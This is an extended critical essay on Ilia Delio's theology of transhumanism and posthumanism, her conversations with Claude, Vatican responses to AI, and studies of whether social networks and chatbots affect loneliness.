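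Widening a community does not require machines. Delio's claim about the natures of Jesus also conflicts with the Council of Chalcedon, which in 451 defined Christ as one person in two natures "without confusion". The bishops meant to rule out a blend of the two, which would have left Christ neither fully God nor fully human. Delio may not mind the conflict, since she says she would set aside most Catholic doctrines if she were pope. But the council's formula suits her better than her own phrase, because it describes two unlike things in the closest possible union, with neither absorbed by the other. That description would reassure people who are nervous about machines.

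The comparison between Christ's divinity and a pacemaker is limited. A surgeon can replace a pacemaker when its battery runs down, and the patient remains the same person, but no orthodox Christian thinks of Christ's divinity that way. People also make pacemakers, whereas Christians believe that God made people. The comparison does support the modest point that union with something unlike oneself need not corrupt. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds mixture horrifying in itself, but it doesn't help us decide which mixtures to welcome, since some, such as lead in the blood, are harmful.

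### Claude and a digital Delio

A chatbot fits the comparison even less well. A pacemaker regulates one person's heartbeat, whereas Claude answers in sentences, many other people use it, and the company that makes it can change it. Delio describes Claude as a companion more than as part of herself. She compares the insights from their exchanges to watching the sun rise over the ocean. She calls the practice "LLM splicing", after large language models, the kind of program Claude is, and she values the space between herself and the program more than anything in its answers.

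In the Center for Christogenesis' *AI, Wisdom, and the Awakening Noosphere*, she supports this with the philosopher Andy Clark's description of people as "natural-born cyborgs", whose thinking has always extended into their tools. Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known example in 1998. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down addresses in a notebook that he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind, partly because he automatically trusts what he finds there. Delio challenges Claude instead of trusting it automatically, so by this test it is not part of her mind. It could become more so only if she became less critical.

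Tami Simon told Delio in an interview that Sounds True was thinking of building a digital entity that would use a teacher's archive to answer questions. Delio was open to having avatars reply on her behalf, "as long as I don't have to do anything". This is quite different from the transhumanist immortality she rejects. A person who uploads his mind hopes to go on living as the copy, whereas Delio would not expect to experience anything through an avatar. It would draw only on her books and recordings to produce sentences she might plausibly have written. If it kept running after her death, she would survive roughly as Augustine does through the books in a library, except that the avatar would also produce new text.

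That exception might cause trouble. Delio has changed her mind about technology several times, and an avatar that drew on everything she had written would have to choose between her views or average them. She also says that the value of a conversation lies in what happens between the people having it, so she could learn nothing from one she did not attend.

But Delio warned Simon that AI "can easily slip into a kind of god", because it can seem to offer a wholeness that people will find only within themselves.

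### The Catholic objection

Like Delio, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, warns against the idolatry of putting AI in the place of God. Its objection to the cyborg concerns the body. It teaches that spirit and matter in a human being "are not two natures united" but form a single nature. The body is therefore part of the person, not a shell that the person owns. The document also teaches that human intelligence develops through bodily experience, starting with a baby's first sensations, and that a machine has no such history.

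In note 9, the two Vatican offices apply this to both movements. They write that transhumanists expect technology to overcome biological limits, while posthumanists expect it to alter people until they no longer count as human. In the offices' view, both groups see the body mainly as "an obstacle" and forget that it is part of who a person is. A reader named Chris quoted the note to Delio in the comments on her noosphere essay.

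The International Theological Commission, a body of Vatican theological advisers, developed the argument in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026). It asks whether resentment of real life is a good starting point for progress. If people must become more perfect to be acceptable, those who exist now may start to look superfluous. The commission also points out that hospitals and schools grew out of shared needs. If a rich minority no longer fell ill, it might see little reason to keep paying for hospitals.

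Pope Leo XIV discusses transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 115 to 118 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026. In Delio's summary for the Center for Christogenesis, Leo rejects the vision of a human-machine hybrid that crosses into "a new evolutionary stage" and argues that people love, suffer and open themselves to God through their limits. For example, someone who could never fall ill would never need anyone to sit up with them at night. Leo also asks people to cherish shared meals and time spent with the lonely, where physical presence is crucial. Cardinal Fernandez (2026), who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, adds that some posthumanists think humanity has reached its "expiry date" and should make way for a new form of life.

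Very little of this describes Hayles. She wrote her book against the idea that a mind could do without a body, and she hoped for a version of the posthuman that "celebrates finitude", which is nearly Leo's own position. The International Theological Commission traces the dreams of both movements to knowledge "without a body, without limits, without ties", the idea that Hayles attacked. The Commission is more accurate, and fair to Haraway, when it says that posthumanists question whether the human has a fixed form worth preserving and make the boundary with machines fluid. But it also calls posthumanism a form of escapism that begins from a "radical devaluation of the human". Its reading list omits Haraway and Hayles but includes Cary Wolfe's *What Is Posthumanism?*, and Wolfe explicitly opposes fantasies of disembodiment. The Vatican's description fits Moravec better, and Hayles criticized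 him too.

Another Catholic objection does apply to Hayles. She describes the self as an amalgam of parts whose boundaries keep shifting. If relations make a person, then an old man with dementia, no visitors and no telephone seems less of a person than the nurse who looks after him. The commission cites an earlier Vatican declaration that such a man keeps his complete dignity even when he cannot use his abilities. Hayles could say that she is describing how people think and act, not ranking their worth, but then their worth has to come from somewhere else. Delio does have a good and thoroughly traditional answer, because she believes that God is present in the depths of every person, whether or not anyone visits.

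### "Remain" and "become"

Delio replied to the Vatican twice in 2026. In her noosphere essay she called the Vatican's concerns in *Antiqua et Nova* "genuinely good" but said that they miss the point, because the human person is unfinished and still evolving. She attributed the Church's fears to a medieval picture of humanity that leaves out science and technology. That criticism is unfair, because *Antiqua et Nova* says in its second paragraph that no account of being human can exclude "our scientific and technological abilities".

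In June, in the National Catholic Reporter, Delio objected to Leo's statement that people's duty in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". She thinks "remain" assumes that we already know what a human being is, and she called the answer "too small". She prefers "become". She argues that since Leo himself teaches that relationships make the person, a vast new web of relations that includes machines should be the next way persons are formed, rather than the end of personhood.

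But Leo bases his idea of relationship on the Trinity, whose persons love one another, so his idea does not necessarily cover every connection. In the longer version of her reply, Delio concedes that a machine, however sophisticated, cannot counterfeit genuine community, which is hard to reconcile with her calling Claude a very good friend. She also now agrees with Leo that technology is not neutral, because its makers build a vision of the human into it. In 2014 she wrote that technology is neither good nor bad and has whatever value people give it.

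The verb "become" cannot support Delio's argument, because a person can remain something and still grow. A mother who asks her son to remain honest is not asking him to stop growing up. The International Theological Commission denies that human nature is "fixed and static" and describes it as an inner principle that inclines people towards their fulfilment. It also welcomes a desire to go beyond oneself, provided that this does not end in replacing the human. Delio and the Commission both want people to become something, but they disagree about which changes would fulfil them. Because people can also become cruel, the word "become" does not settle that disagreement.

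Delio argues more broadly that evolution has always crossed thresholds. She holds that human beings emerged when an earlier form surpassed itself, and that to fear the next threshold is "to fear where Christ is already drawing us". Yet most lineages have died out, and early primates did not have to decide whether to become human. Delio also accepts Teilhard's warning that convergence without love would lead to totalitarianism, so there is good reason to fear a threshold that might lead there.

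Delio has a more original explanation for Leo's observation that people now turn to AI for counsel, companionship and even love. In her view, the Church placed God wholly outside the person and left the inside empty, so people project the missing divinity onto the machine. She blames the theology of Thomas Aquinas. But Aquinas taught that God is in all things, at their innermost, and Augustine wrote that God was more inward to him than his own inmost self. If Catholics have lost that sense, poor preaching is a more likely cause than Aquinas. Many people may also turn to a chatbot simply because it is available at any hour.

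## Individual enhancement or shared evolution

Delio's own test of whether a change would fulfil human beings is union. She thinks people become more by joining more deeply with one another and with the Earth, and that a technology is good if it helps them do so. In *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe*, she contrasts this union with what she takes to be the transhumanist goal of "individual perfection through technological means".

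The contrast combines a claim about value with a claim about history. The first is that living longer or becoming cleverer gains a person little that matters unless he also becomes closer to others. The second is that evolution advances through union, so people who work only on themselves are working against the direction of the universe. A reader can accept the first claim without the second, as do many parents who have never heard of Teilhard but would rather have a loving child than a brilliant one.

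In *The Second Fire*, Delio (2026) extends the historical claim back to the beginning of matter. She models this on an experience she had on a beach that summer, when a single presence seemed to hold the water, the sand and herself, and each became more fully itself. She thinks the same pattern appears at every level from molecules to persons.

Biology partly supports her. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells, and every animal is a union of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone. The parts do become more distinct. A nerve cell, for example, does things that no free-living cell can. But the parts also lose their independence. A mitochondrion can't survive outside the cell, and a healthy body kills billions of its own cells every day. Delio needs union among persons to work differently, and the history of cells doesn't show that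 it will.

### Where Delio draws the line

Tony Sundermeier, a pastor in Atlanta, and Brent Macon, a technology entrepreneur, interviewed Delio for "Transhumanism: Where Is the Line?", an episode of their podcast, The New Garden. According to the show, they wanted to know where healing ends and "playing God" begins. Delio instead asked which innovations heal persons and communities and which "fragment our bonds", according to the Center for Christogenesis' *Ilia Delio on The New Garden*.

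Delio therefore judges a device by its effects on relationships and does not object to it merely because it goes inside the body. This is consistent with her welcoming the cyborg. Her criterion is hard to apply when a device strengthens one relationship and weakens another. A cochlear implant can help a deaf child talk with her hearing grandparents, but some Deaf people oppose such implants for children because they fear the loss of a community that shares a sign language. Parents can use Delio's question to identify what is at stake for both sides, but it does not settle whether their child should have an implant.

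### An illustration: the memory implant

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a history teacher buys an implant that lets her recall almost everything she reads or hears.

A transhumanist such as Bostrom would ask whether the implant is safe, whether she chose it freely and whether other people could have one too. If so, he would probably count it as a clear gain. A good memory is useful to her even if all her neighbours have one.

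Hayles would start by noting that the teacher never remembered things alone, because she had her lesson notes and a husband who knew all the birthdays. The implant changes that arrangement, perhaps by making the husband's help unnecessary. Hayles need not object to this, but she would object to an advertisement promising a mind that depends on nobody.

Delio would judge a teacher's memory implant by how the teacher uses it, which cannot be known when she buys it. If the teacher remembers that a pupil's father is ill and asks after him, the implant has served what Teilhard called "more being". But she may find it harder to forgive if she remembers every slight.

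These judgements are compatible. The implant could be safe and widely available, and the teacher could use it kindly while still relying on her husband. Delio disagrees with Bostrom only if he thinks a better memory is enough for a good life, which he does not, or if she thinks enhancement usually makes people less loving, for which she would need evidence.

The implant also raises a difficulty for the posthuman view that Delio shares with Hayles. Carla Mae Streeter's *Transhumanism: Transformation or Transfiguration?* summarises a webinar of December 2020 in which Delio presented the posthuman person as a node in a network. The theologian John Haught, who responded to her, was concerned that human uniqueness should not disappear, by which he meant each person's ability to pay attention, understand, judge and act responsibly. If the manufacturer updates the implant and the teacher loses her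 memories of a summer, she has to be able to say that those memories were hers and that she did not agree to the change. Consent requires a distinct person who can give or refuse it, even if that person has never been as independent as the modern picture of the self suggests.

### Nuns, "nones" and the Earth

Delio's most concrete picture of shared evolution concerns convents. *Way of posthuman life could revitalize religious communities* (Delio, 2019) considers the friendships forming between Catholic sisters and "nones", people who practise no particular religion. A residency programme had brought some younger nones to live alongside sisters.

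Delio thinks the two groups understand community differently. The nones see it as something people keep constructing, along with their own identities. She wants religious orders to become more like this, as open networks of people of different ages, races, genders and spiritual traditions who live by the Gospel in the marketplace instead of running large institutions. She calls such groups "sacred hotspots", and nones and nuns would together become "Ones". She asks religious orders to "say goodbye to Pachomius", the Egyptian monk who organised some of the first monasteries in the fourth century.

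Their primary community would be the Earth. Delio uses Teilhard's word "terrestrian" for a person who lives this way. She distinguishes belonging to the Earth, as a sister belongs to her convent, from having an environmental policy, which many religious orders already have.

A convent can demand commitments from its members that a planet-wide community cannot, which limits an otherwise attractive comparison. When a sister is ninety and confused, particular people have promised to look after her, and they can't easily leave when it becomes tedious, as people in an open network can. The residency took place among women who had made lifelong promises, which may have been part of what drew the nones. Delio could reply that many of these communities are dying anyway, so they can't be kept as they are. That is a strong reason to try something new, but an order could admit new kinds of members and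 still ask them to promise to stay.

The column's only example of the new community is a group of people who moved in together and ate ice cream, although it discusses at length cybernetic systems and people who live from "the splice" between biology and machine.

### Is transhumanism individualist?

Transhumanists generally want enhancement for others as well as themselves. The 2009 Transhumanist Declaration calls for solidarity with people around the globe and responsibility towards future generations, and it advocates the well-being of animals as well as humans. Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values" makes wide access a basic condition of the transhumanist project, along with global security, since nobody can benefit from enhancement if humanity destroys itself.

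In *Transhumanism or Ultrahumanism?*, an article on the website of Delio's institute, Nicastro accuses transhumanists of pursuing individual enhancement "over and against the flourishing of all life". But Max More's definition of the movement, which Nicastro quotes just before this, refers to improving "the human condition" and contains nothing against other forms of life.

Delio finds more interesting support in Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. She quotes his hope that humanity would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and not just an individual here and there. She thinks Bostrom took over Huxley's word and looked to technology for salvation. But Huxley was also a prominent member of the British eugenics movement, and twentieth-century governments sterilised people against their will for the supposed good of the population.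 Present-day transhumanists leave decisions about enhancement to individuals partly because of that record. Teilhard also feared a collective that absorbed persons, so Delio has reason to value this safeguard.

Delio's charge can survive in a narrower form. Giving everyone access to a benefit doesn't change what kind of benefit it is. If every adult on Earth received the teacher's implant for free, they would all remember more, but they might be just as lonely as before. Nobody can distribute friendship that way, because it exists only between people. Delio has found a real gap, since transhumanists have written far more about people's capacities than about the quality of their relationships.

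Bostrom's best reply is that people don't have to choose between capacities and relationships. A grandmother with dementia may forget her grandchildren's names, and a drug that preserved her memory would also preserve much of her relationship with them. Nicastro comes close to agreeing, since he includes relief from "unnecessary physical and spiritual suffering" among the aims of the ultrahuman. Delio also worries about access. According to Audible, she asked in a podcast conversation with the biophysicist Gregory Stock whether AI would become a luxury for rich countries or serve the common good.

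### Is Teilhard on her side?

If Teilhard was himself a transhumanist, Delio can hardly use him against transhumanism. Steinhart argues in detail that Teilhard was a forerunner of the movement. He credits him with supporting genetic engineering and thinking machines, and with foreseeing a global network and an accelerating rise towards superhuman intelligence. Steinhart also had a practical motive, since he thought transhumanists would eventually have to deal with Christianity and that Teilhard could help the two sides talk.

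Delio replies in her 2020 article that Teilhard's vision is "not about enhancement but transformation". She says he wanted people to grow in love and consciousness and did not expect them to reach perfection "through artificial means". She is right about the goal, but her claim about the means is harder to defend, because in *The Phenomenon of Man* Teilhard called for a "nobly human form of eugenics". Whatever he meant by "nobly", he expected people to take charge of their own heredity, and that is an artificial means. A fairer reading is that he welcomed enhancement as long as it served transformation. On that reading, Delio can still use him to criticize people who make enhancement the goal, but not to argue against enhancement in general.

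In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, the Amsterdam theologian Dorobantu (2021) finds a better way to separate Teilhard from Kurzweil. He examines what he calls the "midwife proposal", the idea that humanity's cosmic role is to give birth to a more capable intelligence. Kurzweil expects people to do this by merging with machines. The scientist James Lovelock expected electronic beings to take over without a merger. He guessed that they would think about 10,000 times faster than people, roughly the same ratio as between people and plants. He also thought they would keep humans around to help cool the planet, which he called a "peaceful retirement".

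Dorobantu argues that this view of humanity as a midwife resembles Christian accounts of evolution only on the surface, because they give humanity a quite different role. A midwife is no longer needed after the birth, but in Teilhard's account persons remain themselves in Omega, and their union is the purpose of the whole process. This difference gives Delio a clear objection to Kurzweil that does not depend on how much technology anyone uses.

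Delio weakens it in *Why AI Feels Like Grief*, an essay of July 2026, where she writes that the human is "not the endpoint of cosmic interiorization" and that further "nodes" will come, some of them hybrid or machine-mediated. She adds that people should be fully human in the meantime. But if humanity is only the form that inner life currently takes on Earth, it is not obvious why she could not accept the midwife's role.

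### What the reviewers doubted

Dorobantu had reviewed *Re-Enchanting the Earth* earlier the same year. In Dorobantu (2021), *Ilia Delio, Re-Enchanting the Earth*, he called the book coherent and agreed with much of its criticism of traditional religion, but doubted its optimism. Delio describes a shared planetary consciousness, while Dorobantu saw a world with deep political, economic and religious divisions, which the book largely leaves out. If she thinks these divisions are temporary, he wrote, she is not very different from the futurists who assume technology will solve everything.

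He also doubted that a second axial period is beginning. He granted that concern about the climate, the pandemic and racial injustice had spread across borders, but asked whether this was radical enough to mark a new age. Five years later, Delio's case looks even weaker. In the 2019 column she had assigned baby boomers mainly to the first axial consciousness and Generation Z mainly to the second, though she said the terms were "not meant to be historically precise". Yet Teilhard, her chief example of the new consciousness, was born in 1881, long before either generation. In August 2026 she reported that members of Generation Z give an email or an Instagram post 6.5 seconds of attention, which seems hard to square with the view that they are pioneering a deeper awareness.

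Delio can defend the scheme as a heuristic, but if it does not have to fit the dates, it cannot show that the age of the individual is ending.

The comparison with futurists is only half right for Delio in 2026. In *Lean Toward What is Being Born*, Delio (2026) attacks the American faith in progress and says technology has delivered "the rush of change without the social improvement", which Kurzweil would not write. She also reminds her own university, which had promised to protect the "whole person" from the machine, that whole persons carried out the genocides of the twentieth century. Yet she does sound like Kurzweil when she says there is "no un-networking the world" and treats the wish to wall people off from AI as fear disguised as wisdom. Countries can un-network people to some extent. In December 2025 Australia began to bar children under sixteen from holding accounts on the main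 social media platforms. The ban may or may not work, but the Australians who supported it had at least considered the matter, and Delio gives no reason to think they were only afraid.

Dorobantu's last complaint was that the book hardly discusses artificial minds. He wondered whether a machine might become "a Someone", and whether such a being would need religion too. Delio has since begun to answer in a July 2026 essay, which places machine cognition on the same scale of inner life as everything else, "perhaps low, perhaps higher than we think". This follows from Teilhard's view that all matter has an inside. But in *The Second Fire* she says that nobody can measure this inner life from outside, so her theory allows machines to be persons and gives no way to tell which ones are. If Claude might be someone, her model of community also needs an account of what its human friends owe it and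 whether a company may own it.

Other reviewers asked for more detail. Mary Betz (2022), in *Re-enchanting the Earth*, a short notice for the New Zealand magazine *Tui Motu*, praised Delio's grasp of the history of science but found that her "sweeping assumptions often lack examples or evidence". Elias Kruger, in AI and Faith's review, *Ilia Delio's "Re-enchanting the Earth"*, called the work groundbreaking but thought it had little to offer anyone trying to decide which uses of AI help people flourish. The cochlear implant raises the same difficulty.

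### Do networks bring people together?

Delio has worried about this question for a long time. A former student recalled on the podcast AI Church Toolkit that she taught a course at Georgetown called "Facebook and Jesus". The fear of isolation runs through her 2014 columns and 2016 Chautauqua lecture, while *Re-Enchanting the Earth* is more hopeful. In her spring 2026 essay for the Center for Christogenesis, she wrote that the question was how to direct life with machines towards greater love. She still expresses the older fear in *The Ice Age of the Soul* (Delio, 2026), published in November, where she complains that "social media has flattened us into algorithms".

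Delio's views are more consistent than they look. She thinks a network magnifies whatever its users bring to it, so loving people will use it to unite and empty people will use it to hide. In the August essay she puts this as a question about "the hand, not the sword". If she is right, a network's effects should depend mostly on its users and little on the technology.

Robert Kraut and colleagues found some support for this in Pittsburgh in the 1990s. They followed 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. In 1998 they reported that heavier users talked less with their families and became somewhat lonelier. When they later followed up with many of the same people, most of the harm had disappeared. In a new sample, outgoing people gained the most from the internet, which is what Delio would expect.

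A larger experiment counts against her. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day for the average person. Those who left watched more television alone, but they also spent more time with friends and family. They became slightly happier and less politically polarised, though they knew less about the news. Because the groups were random, there is no reason to think that one was more loving than the other at the start, so the difference came from Facebook. The technology therefore matters as well as the person using it, and its designers have some responsibility for its effects.

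Chatbots may work differently from social networks, since people can use them without interacting with anyone else. In a four-week randomised trial published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. With every version, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

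That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial could not test whether having none would have been better. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested AI companions over shorter periods and found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person.

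Both findings could be true. Loneliness is unpleasant partly because the discomfort drives people to look for company, so someone whose loneliness a chatbot has just relieved may feel less need to telephone her sister. In September 2026, Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* reported that experts were warning of emotional dependency as people took questions about grief, morality and the meaning of life to AI. Delio is better placed than most people who do this, because she has colleagues, readers and a religious community to argue with as well as Claude. Her standard ought first to protect the bonds of someone like a widower who lives alone and may have only the chatbot to talk to.
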